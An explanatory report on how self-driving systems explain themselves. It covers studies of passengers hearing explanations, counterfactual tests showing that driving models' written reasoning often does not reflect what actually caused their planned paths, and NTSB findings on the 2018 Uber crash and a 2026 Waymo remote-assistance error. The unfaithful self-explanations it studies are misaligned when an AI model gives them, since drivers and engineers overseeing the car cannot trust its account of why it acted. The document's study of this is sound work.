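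The short duration of the experiments may be an even bigger problem. Participants in the Kaufman study watched between about five and fourteen minutes of driving in total, and the Oxford passengers rode for roughly a quarter of an hour. On the nearly accurate ride, the Oxford car gave 22 explanations in just over four minutes. At that rate, a passenger on a half-hour commute would hear about 155 explanations each way, seven of them wrong. Four of the 39 passengers already described the explanations on that ride as repetitive. After a month, most people would probably stop listening, and then even accurate explanations would fail the condition of being noticed.

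Regular passengers might learn that the car confuses vans with buses and stop worrying about it, in which case the anxiety in the laboratory was just a first reaction. Or they might get so used to errors that they ignore one that matters. Researchers would have to follow people for months to find out, as Carney and colleagues did with owners of adaptive cruise control.

### The case for detail and the case for restraint

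Detailed explanations, like Tesla's on-screen picture of the surroundings, let people check what the car has perceived. This is most valuable to a Level 2 driver, who can step in when she notices a mistake. Omeiza and colleagues point out that detailed records also help engineers find faults. Vague explanations don't help drivers or engineers in these ways, because they can be true despite many different errors.

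The argument for explaining less is that a warning is of limited use to someone who can't act on it. A Level 4 passenger who hears the car call a pedestrian a cyclist can't take the wheel, and if the car was going to stop for the pedestrian anyway, the explanation only frightens her. Drivers can act on what they hear, but they have less attention to spare, and the unpleasant feelings that Koo and colleagues reported came with a message of only seven words. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that companies should either be confident their explanations are accurate or perhaps not provide them at all.

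Their advice makes sense for explanations that have no connection to the driving, since errors in those would mislead passengers about the car. It is less convincing if the explanations reflect the car's perception, because a company might respond to embarrassing errors by switching off the explanations without fixing the perception. Passengers would be calmer, but they would lose their only sign that the car's perception was wrong.

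Vague explanations can also mislead passengers in a way that less frequent ones don't. When a car is silent, a passenger knows she has no evidence of what it has perceived. If it says "Vehicle ahead", she may think it has recognised the bus, although the message doesn't show that. A reasonable compromise for passengers would be short, specific explanations of manoeuvres whose cause they can't see, with more detail for anyone who asks. For example, a car should explain why it has stopped on an empty street, but it rarely needs to explain stopping at a red light.

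A car generally can't report only its serious errors, because software that has mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist generally doesn't detect the mistake. Whether an error is harmless also depends on what happens next, since a cyclist and a pedestrian may look much the same while waiting at the kerb and then move off at very different speeds. A designer can choose how precisely the car describes what it has perceived, but vaguer wording will hide the serious errors along with the harmless ones.

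## Explanations written by the driving model itself

In the experiments with talking cars, researchers wrote the explanations and decided which ones would be wrong. A car on the road would have to produce its own. In some recent driving software, the neural network that plans the car's path also writes a sentence or two giving a reason for it. These explanations usually make sense, but it is hard to tell whether they describe what made the car brake or turn.

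### From separate modules to one network

Older self-driving software divides the work among modules. When a man is about to step onto a crossing, a detection module turns the sensor data into a list of objects, including a pedestrian 20 metres ahead on the right. A prediction module estimates where he will go, and a planning module chooses a path that avoids him. Engineers design the format in which each module passes its results to the next. If the car fails to brake, they can check the log to see whether the software missed the man, expected him to stay on the kerb, or planned badly.

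An end-to-end network turns camera images directly into a path. Engineers train it on recordings of human driving until its paths come close to those the drivers took. They don't have to decide in advance what information the planner will need. The chip company NVIDIA, in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), reports that the industry increasingly favours this approach, although the networks still perform poorly in rare and dangerous situations.

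A pure end-to-end network doesn't give engineers a list of detected objects or predictions of what those objects will do. It computes a path from images through intermediate numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning. An engineer who wants to know why the car braked can't tell from these numbers whether the network detected a man, what it predicted he would do, or whether it was reacting to a shadow beside him. *A Survey on Vision Language Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists this lack of interpretability among the main weaknesses of end-to-end driving. Burrell attributes this kind of opacity to learned systems.

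### Wayve's talking models

One response is to have the network describe its driving in words. The British company Wayve tried this in 2023 with LINGO-1, a model that commented on driving and answered questions about it. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve trained it on spoken commentary that its drivers recorded as they drove. When a Financial Times journalist asked whether it could park at a roadside bus stop, LINGO-1 replied that it could, a mistake that anyone who knows the parking rules could catch. The National (2023) reports that Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said the model might need "a little more training".

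Wayve's LINGO-2 drove the car itself, unlike its predecessor, LINGO-1. It took in camera images, the car's speed and the route, and produced both a path and a commentary, as IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary* describes. Engineers call this a vision-language-action model. In its announcement, published by Automotive World as *Driving with Language*, Wayve presented LINGO-2 as the first such model tested on public roads and claimed that linking language to action would help both to explain the driving and to determine it, two things a model could do independently.

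### How Alpamayo-R1 learns to give reasons

NVIDIA has published much more detail about Alpamayo-R1. The model receives video from the car's cameras, a record of the car's recent motion and, optionally, route instructions. It first writes a short piece of reasoning. At an all-way stop, for example, it wrote that the car was stopping because of the stop sign and other traffic, including a black SUV and a white pickup. It then plans a path for roughly the next six seconds, as 64 points a tenth of a second apart. The text feeds into the part of the network that produces the path, so it could influence the driving.

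To teach the model to write these reasons, NVIDIA assembled 700,000 video segments with matching text. An annotator starts just before a recorded driver changed what he was doing. She looks at the previous two seconds and notes anything that might have mattered, such as a red light or a cyclist. Then she watches the next six seconds, picks the driver's decision from a fixed list, and writes a sentence linking the decision to its causes. Because she looks for causes only in the earlier footage, she can't cite a pedestrian who hadn't yet appeared. People write or check roughly a tenth of the data, and language models such as GPT-5 label the rest by a similar procedure.

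This is more careful than the labelling in the older datasets NVIDIA criticises, which might attribute a manoeuvre to sunny weather or wide roads. But the annotator still has to infer why somebody else braked. She might connect a slowing car to a nearby pedestrian when the driver was slowing for a bend. Even if she is right, she has explained the human driver's decision, and a network that learns to imitate both her explanation and the driver's path hasn't necessarily learned to report how it arrived at that path. Wayve's recorded commentaries reduced the guesswork about the human driver, but training on them doesn't ensure that a network reports its own reasons either.

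NVIDIA has reasonably good evidence that reasoning improves the model's driving. On difficult recorded scenes, the model's best attempt out of six was off by an average of 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 metres for a version trained only on paths. In 75 demanding simulations, the reasoning model left the road in 11% of runs and the paths-only version in 17%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

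NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026), a page promoting the later Alpamayo 1.5, also claims that the model's written reasons improve safety auditing and build trust. Better driving doesn't establish this, because learning to write about cyclists might make a network better at recognising them even if the sentences it writes on the road have little to do with the path it chooses.

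### "Slowing for the pedestrian"

An explanation can be plausible to the reader without being faithful to what caused the decision. Nobody can tell the difference from the wording alone, so researchers change the text or the camera images, for example, then run the model again and see whether the path changes.

Take a hypothetical car that has slowed from 12 to 8 metres per second over the last two seconds because of a bend. A pedestrian is now stepping onto a crossing 20 metres ahead. The model writes "Slowing for the pedestrian" and plans to keep losing speed at the same rate, which would stop the car after 16 metres, four metres short of the crossing. This looks like good driving with an accurate explanation. But suppose the network has ignored the pedestrian and simply continued the slowing it found in the car's speed history. Four runs of the model would expose this:

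| What the researcher changes | Text | Distance planned for the next 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Slowing for the pedestrian" | 15 m |
| Replaces the text | "Road clear, keeping speed" | 15 m |
| Removes the pedestrian from the images | "Road clear, keeping speed" | 15 m |
| Changes the speed history to a steady 8 m/s | "Slowing for the pedestrian" | 24 m |

Replacing the text isn't enough to prove that the explanation was unfaithful. If seeing the pedestrian caused both the explanation and the braking, the explanation would be true even though it didn't influence the path. The researcher therefore also has to remove the pedestrian. The car still plans to slow down without him, so he wasn't the reason. In the last run, he is back on the crossing and the text is reassuring, but the car would reach him in two and a half seconds without braking.

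A network can easily learn this habit. Cars seldom change speed abruptly, so their recent motion predicts the next few seconds very well. Training rewards the network for producing a path like the human driver's, whichever input it used.

### What happens when researchers change the inputs

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found something similar in models they trained themselves. They had GPT-4.1 write the reasoning for about 50,000 examples from recorded drives, then trained several versions of a vision-language model, withholding different information from each. They tested the versions on 14 types of traffic situation, with up to 200 scenes of each, and scored the plans for the next three seconds in two ways. One score compares the plan with what the human driver did. The other comes from a simulation in which a car follows the model's plans and the surrounding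 traffic doesn't react to the car.

| What the model used | Score against the human driver | Score in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, written reasoning, motion and route | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Cameras, motion and route | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Motion and route only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Cameras and written reasoning only | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The version given only motion and route could not see the road, yet it did as well as the version that could see and reason. The test is partly to blame, since a model that cannot see would presumably do worse over a longer stretch in which a light turned red. The model in the last row did much worse, but this is less surprising than it looks because it had to guess its own speed and destination from pictures. Still, if the reasoning had been guiding the plans, removing it should have made some difference.

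Song and colleagues also took a model that had already learned to reason and replaced the decision in its text with an incompatible one from another scene. Its score in simulation barely moved, from 92.38 to 92.17. The score might hide some changes, because different paths can score similarly. In a more revealing test, they kept the images the same but mirrored the car's recent sideways movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The model's planned manoeuvre also switched sides, but in every sample they inspected from this test, the text still gave reasons for the original direction.

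They concluded that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the plan. That may be too broad, since their models received the motion history as text, which perhaps made that history unusually easy to rely on.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models released by other teams, including Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo 1.5 and AutoVLA. They edited each model's reasoning, let it plan again, and measured the average distance between the new path and the old one. Any rewording can change the path slightly, so they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase. For comparison, they also blanked the camera input. The results below are in metres. AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models were tested on the same set of recordings.

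| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Replacing it with meaningless characters also affected them more than most of the false decisions did. Both models seem to depend on having something in that position, and much less on what it is.

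Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of its written reasoning. Changing the decision in the text moved the planned path by 0.64 metres on average and its endpoint by about two metres, which could matter a good deal in traffic. But deleting the text had almost no more effect than rewording it, so the model plans nearly the same path without a written reason, even though a false one can push it off course. Changing the decision also had only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

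A developer could reasonably argue that a car should resist false text. If the cameras show a pedestrian and someone inserts "The path is clear", the car should not accelerate. But in that case the images determine how the car drives, and the text is at best a separate description of the same scene that someone still has to check for accuracy.

Manalu and colleagues tried to do this by editing objects out of the images. They prepared 425 cases in which one of three models had named an object as important, such as a stopped truck. After the removal, the new text no longer treated the object as present, which suggests that the reasoning depends on the images. The planned path didn't always change with the text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's text switched from nudging right around a truck to nudging left for another vehicle, but the model planned roughly the same path. The researchers give examples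 of this mismatch but no overall rate, so it isn't clear how common it is.

They also ran a simpler check without editing anything. When the text specified left or right, AutoVLA's path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. The path matched the text in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, which is about what chance would produce. This may be a harsh test for the Alpamayo models, because the published examples of their reasoning involve small nudges around obstacles, and on a curving road the bend could easily outweigh a nudge in the other direction. AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended seven metres apart, which suggests that many of them were actual turns.

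Song and colleagues found that the text had almost no effect on the driving, while the other study found a real effect in Alpamayo 1.5. Neither study found a model whose written reasons accounted for most of its driving.

### What the driver can check

The driver of the hypothetical car reads "Slowing for the pedestrian". She can see the pedestrian and feel the car braking, so she knows those parts are correct. She can't check whether the car is braking because of the pedestrian, since that would require running the same scene again without the pedestrian. The explanation is plausible, and she has to judge it on that basis.

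None of the experiments with talking cars tested whether people can spot an explanation that fits the scene but misstates the cause. Hamid and colleagues played prerecorded messages that didn't come from any driving software, so the messages couldn't be faithful or unfaithful to it. The nearest evidence comes from Kaufman and colleagues, whose viewers lost confidence in a car that gave wrong reasons. But those reasons named a cyclist when the viewers could see a pedestrian. Most drivers would probably accept an unfaithful explanation that named the right pedestrian, because nothing they could see would contradict it.

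The harm would probably come later. After reading several such messages, the driver may come to believe that her car brakes for people on crossings. If she is supervising a Level 2 system, she then has a reason to watch crossings less closely, and one day the car will approach one without slowing down. With Tesla's display, she has to assume that the car will respond to an object, whereas with a written explanation she reads that it has.

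This kind of message can meet most of the five conditions. The car shows it, and the driver notices it and understands it in time to act. But she needs to know that the car was following its speed history, and that information was never available to her.

The length of these explanations is also a problem. In NVIDIA's timing tests, Alpamayo-R1 wrote 40 tokens (word fragments), or about 30 words, in 70 milliseconds. Reading them aloud would take around 12 seconds, but the path they were meant to explain lasts only six. The manufacturer would have to shorten the text for a driver or passenger, and a summary can misstate a cause even when the original was faithful.

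### Training the words to match the driving

Developers know that a model's explanations may not match its driving. In *SimLingo*, a project involving Wayve, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that language is useful for driving only if it is aligned with the car's actions, and they train their model on a task meant to align the two. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* warns that a model trained only by imitation can give explanations that contradict its path. To address this, NVIDIA uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts and training favours the ones that score best.

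NVIDIA tried different scoring schemes on a small version of the model. Another AI model graded the reasoning from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference text for the scene. A simple program identified the actions in the model's path, such as braking or steering left, and checked whether the reasoning described the same actions. The path error below is the average distance between the model's path and the human driver's.

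| Training | Grade for reasoning | Agreement between text and path | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| With a reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| With a further reward for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| With a further reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for its reasoning, its explanations scored much higher but matched the car's behaviour less often. A company that polished its explanations until customers liked them could also make them less faithful to the car's behaviour without noticing. Adding the reward for agreement between explanation and behaviour fixed much of the mismatch and also improved the driving. So the developers are right that they can train the text to match the action.

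A faithful explanation must also give the real reason for the action, however. In the pedestrian example, the text describes the car slowing and the path slows, so the program would give full marks for agreement. If the annotator had also named the pedestrian as the reason, the reasoning would get a high grade too. Neither score depends on whether the car would have slowed without the pedestrian. To reward explanations that identify the real cause, NVIDIA would have to run scenes with and without the pedestrian during training and compare the paths, which would be slower and more expensive.

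Tests by Manalu and colleagues suggest that this kind of training helps somewhat. The version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested had learned only by imitation, while Alpamayo 1.5 had also been trained with reinforcement learning. The later model responded more consistently to changes in the meaning of its text, but it was no better at going in the direction it had stated. Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding accurate plans and reasoning in the required format. Their model didn't plan any better, so the choice of reward probably matters more than the method.

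The argument that reasoning text helps with debugging is stronger, because engineers can check the text against a second source, which drivers lack. If the text describes an ordinary road when the images show construction barriers, as happened with an early version of Alpamayo-R1, the mismatch is a good clue that something went wrong. Engineers can then test that clue by editing the scene. If they don't, they may fix the wrong problem, for instance by adding thousands of pedestrian clips to train a model that is actually copying its own speed history.

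Even unfaithful explanations could help warn of problems. NVIDIA suggests that written reasoning could allow safety checks while the car is driving, and software could flag any plan that contradicts its explanation. But with an agreement score of 0.83, about one plan in six would fail the check. An engineer could review those failures after a test drive, but a driver would soon ignore such frequent warnings.

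## The test driver in the 2018 Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a 44-year-old Uber test driver was alone at the wheel of a modified Volvo XC90 in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph when Elaine Herzberg, 49, pushed a bicycle across the road ahead of it, where there was no pedestrian crossing. The car hit and killed her.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for 20 months. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws on the software's log and a video of the operator, so we can compare what the car had detected with where she was looking.

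### The last six seconds

The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted where it would go.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | First detection, by radar: "vehicle", not in the car's path | Looking down; has a clear line of sight, but the car is on a bend and even an attentive driver might miss Herzberg |
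| 5.2 | "Other"; no motion history, so predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | "Vehicle"; history lost, predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Still "vehicle"; predicted to travel along the next lane | Looking down; the car leaves the bend, and an attentive driver could now see Herzberg |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other", losing the history each time | Looking down |
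| 2.6 | "Bicycle"; history lost, predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Still "bicycle"; predicted to travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other"; history lost, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle"; history lost, fully in the car's path; too late to steer around it; one-second delay before braking begins, with no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
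| 0.2 | Delay ends; first alert sounds; plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off when the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Impact at about 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that each time the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions. Software needs at least two positions to work out that something is moving. If it records a woman in one place and then a metre further to the right, it can predict that she will keep crossing, but if it relabels her in between, it has only one position and can't calculate her speed.

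A second assumption in the software was that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. When one of these labels lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software predicted that Herzberg would travel along the road, when she was walking across it. Even if the system had correctly classified her as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted her path straight away, because Uber hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. It could have predicted this from her movement if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

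The investigators could trace these errors because Uber's software handled classification, prediction and planning separately, unlike the end-to-end networks in newer cars. The operator had a tablet that, according to the NTSB, displayed the route and the car's movement and let her record unusual events. The investigators don't describe any display of what the software had detected, so even if she had watched the tablet constantly, she apparently wouldn't have learned that the software kept relabelling the object ahead.

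In terms of the five conditions, the software never had the information that a person was crossing. It could have reported that it couldn't settle on a classification, but the car didn't show this to the driver. Showing every change of label might not have helped, because she would have had to look away from the road to read them. A simple sound when the classification of an object near the car's path kept changing would have been more useful, provided it didn't go off all the time.

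### Why the car neither braked nor warned her

Uber limited emergency braking because it worried about false alarms. It defined an emergency as a situation that required decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared, roughly 0.7 g, or increasing braking very abruptly. When the software detected one, it suppressed braking for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. That second was also supposed to give the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began.

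If the car could still avoid the collision within its braking limits, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe.

Uber's concern was reasonable, given the risks of phantom braking. Other vehicles rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times between September 2016 and March 2018, though the NTSB doesn't attribute those crashes to false alarms. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay before braking could make technical sense in a prototype, but found that not braking when a crash was unavoidable made testing more dangerous.

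The same concern is a much weaker argument for not alerting the driver, because an unnecessary sound is annoying but doesn't cause an emergency stop. The investigators record Uber's reason for delaying the braking, but no separate reason for delaying the alert.

According to the final report, the system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. This corrects METRO Magazine's earlier account, based on the preliminary findings, that the system wasn't designed to alert the operator at all.

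The one-second delay probably mattered less than the misclassification. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph, rather than the actual 39. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had spent more than four seconds failing to predict that she would cross.

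An unmodified Volvo would probably have done better than Uber's modified one. The car came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched both off whenever its system was driving. Both companies considered Uber's system and Volvo's incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking began 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

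Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on the conflicting commands, so the two systems could run together after all.

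### What the operator was doing

Records from a video service show that the operator's account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times.

The phone was out of the camera's view during the drive, so the NTSB had to infer what she was looking at. The evidence is strong, because the video shows her putting a phone in that part of the console before setting off. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no input from her for about 19 minutes.

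The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, which had led to poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a reliable machine too little. The NTSB listed two other contributing factors: Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment.

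The NTSB doesn't assign legal blame. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable, then charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Why Uber removed the second person

When the operator joined Uber in June 2017, each test car carried two people. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the person behind the wheel watched how the car drove and stood ready to take over, while the other noted abnormal behaviour, called out road signs and communicated with the base.

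Uber phased out the second role that autumn. It told investigators that the new tablet made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more cars. Some other companies, such as Cruise, General Motors' self-driving business, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

Uber's explanation covers the second person's paperwork but not the benefit of having a second person watch the road. If two people each looked away 34% of the time, independently of each other, both would be looking away only about 12% of the time. Their lapses wouldn't be independent, since one could distract the other, but a colleague in the next seat would also make it harder to watch television. Without that colleague, the remaining operator had to use the tablet herself, which gave her another reason to look away from the road.

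Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Most checks followed a report of a possible violation, so Uber may well have missed others who broke the policy. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, and the company had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

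The division had more than 1,000 employees but no dedicated safety manager, no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was responsible for safety management but had no experience in it.

### Would an attentive operator have prevented it?

The NTSB concluded that if the test driver had been paying attention, she would likely have been able to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. In a night-time test at the site, an officer driving the same car could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, though this was easier than the real task because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew someone would be there.

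Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings, and several operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians on the road.

Still, an attentive operator who saw Herzberg would have had to guess whether the car was about to stop by itself, which an ordinary driver doesn't have to do. Uber expected operators to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent, which encouraged them to wait. The car was also slowing slightly just before impact because it was due to turn right at the next junction. An operator could have thought it had detected Herzberg and was giving way. She would have had only a few seconds to react, and a moment's hesitation could have used up much of that time.

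### Was her inattention predictable?

The job made it likely that some operators would stop paying attention. This operator had completed the same 11.2-mile loop 73 times with the system driving. Her regular shift ran from 4 pm to 2:30 am, and Uber's rules allowed up to 4.5 hours of driving between mandatory breaks. She was supposed to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, although she usually wouldn't need to use either. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and pointed to the 73 successful trips as an explanation for her complacency.

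However, predictable inattention doesn't fully explain the driver's behaviour. Her account began streaming at 9:16 pm, about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that trip can't have been the cause, though months of uneventful trips might have been. The NTSB described prolonged distraction like hers as a typical effect of automation complacency. But putting on a television programme is more deliberate than letting one's mind wander, and she knew that Uber prohibited phone use.

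The job itself would be the main problem if most other operators also looked away for a third of the trip, while her own choices would matter more if hardly any did. The true rate can't be calculated from the 18 known violations because Uber couldn't document how often it had checked its operators.

The test driver's inattention explains why nobody braked for Herzberg that night, but given how the job was designed, Uber shouldn't have relied on one person to brake every time. These problems need different remedies. Punishing an operator might deter others from using their phones, but it doesn't help those who follow the rules and still lose concentration.

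Uber's later changes dealt with both problems. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's motion history after reclassifying it. The company said that in a simulation of the crash, the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

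### Safety monitors in robotaxis

The crash also influenced the rules for test drivers. In its 2018 guidance, Pennsylvania asked companies testing above 25 mph to use two operators or give a single operator enhanced training. By the time of the NTSB's final report, every company testing there used two. Arizona still had no special requirements for a test car with an operator inside.

Companies have kept using in-car monitors as they open robotaxi services to the public. When Tesla launched its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat. The employee could watch the road but had no steering wheel or pedals, and so needed an early warning and a quick way to stop the car even more than Uber's operator did.

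People who know only that a monitor is aboard know little about how much protection she provides. It would be more useful for a company to disclose whether her display shows which objects the car plans to avoid, whether an alert sounds when the software is unsure, and how many seconds she then has to act. The company could also use cameras like those that check ordinary drivers to measure how often its monitors look away, and publish the results. Remote assistants need much the same information.

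## The remote assistant in the 2026 Waymo school bus incident

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side, were out. The street has no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. A driverless Jaguar belonging to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, was coming the other way with nobody aboard. The car stopped, but after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, it drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

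The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from video evidence. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it, going the same way as the bus. The Waymo's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", the Waymo set off, and the car behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

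In *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, Shepardson (2026) reported that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's question. The NTSB says all four cars passed before the remote assistant answered, but it doesn't explain why the software asked. If the other cars did prompt the question, the behaviour of lawbreaking drivers made the software less certain of what it had detected.

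The NTSB describes its findings as preliminary and has not yet determined a probable cause. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*), which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

### Advising a car and driving it

The agent in Michigan couldn't steer the Jaguar or press its brakes. That would have been remote driving, and Waymo says it doesn't use remote drivers. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) likens the specialists who advise Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who help human truck drivers. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because they monitor a flight for its whole duration. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its agents wait for a car to send a request and don't watch any car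 continuously.

Waymo described the procedure in a letter to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, published with Interiano's letter. The software contacts remote assistance when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed without help. It matches the request with an available agent with the right certification. The agent usually replies within seconds, then returns to a pool and takes the next request, which may come from a car in another city. Tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

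According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), agents can see live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and they can rewind the footage to see what led up to the request. Most exchanges consist of a question from the car and an answer from the agent, for example about which lane an odd arrangement of cones closes. In harder cases, the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or draw a suggested path.

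Agents also deal with the aftermath of crashes. On 23 January, eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. An agent in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo doesn't design its cars' requests to agents for avoiding collisions, which usually happen too fast for a car to consult anyone.

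The line between advising a car and driving it is less clear than the companies suggest. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, though as of February 2026 it had never used the tool outside training. Tesla's remote staff can take direct control at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

Changing Lanes, a newsletter, compares Waymo's agents to air traffic controllers, who guide aircraft without flying them. Koopman objects in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo's assurance that the car is always "in charge" of driving doesn't rule out humans doing some of it. The Austin incident partly supports him, because deciding whether to stay stopped for a school bus is part of driving, and that decision seems to have depended on a human's answer.

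### Which advice the car can check

Waymo stresses that its software can reject an agent's advice. In one of its videos, an agent proposes a path, and the car waits before taking it because a cyclist is about to cross. The software can make that check by itself because it has detected the cyclist and can calculate that the car and the cyclist would collide.

A factual answer is harder to check. The software presumably sent the question because it hadn't determined whether the signals were active, so it had no reliable information to check the "No" against. The lane ahead may well have been clear, in which case a collision check would have found no problem with driving on. Proceeding was wrong because the lights and stop arms meant the car had to stop, and the question was about those signals.

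This may explain how a Waymo car with a working safety check could still have passed the bus, though neither Waymo nor the NTSB has confirmed it. All seven companies in Senator Edward J. Markey's inquiry claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office's report on the inquiry, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this claim. The incident shows that the claim is too broad, since a car may be good at rejecting advice to drive into something and still accept a false statement about a traffic signal.

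### Why the agent may have answered "No"

The agent's answer was wrong, since video shows the stop arms extended as the car passed. Nobody outside the investigation knows why the agent gave it. The NTSB hasn't published what was on the agent's screen, how long the agent looked at it or whether the agent had the option to answer "I can't tell".

The agent may have had a poor picture. The weather was clear, but the car was heading east about half an hour after sunrise, so low sun might have washed out the lights of a bus in front of it. The agent could also have glanced at the flashing lights at a moment when they were dark. Neither would explain as easily how the agent missed two stop arms. The NTSB doesn't mention glare, so this is conjecture.

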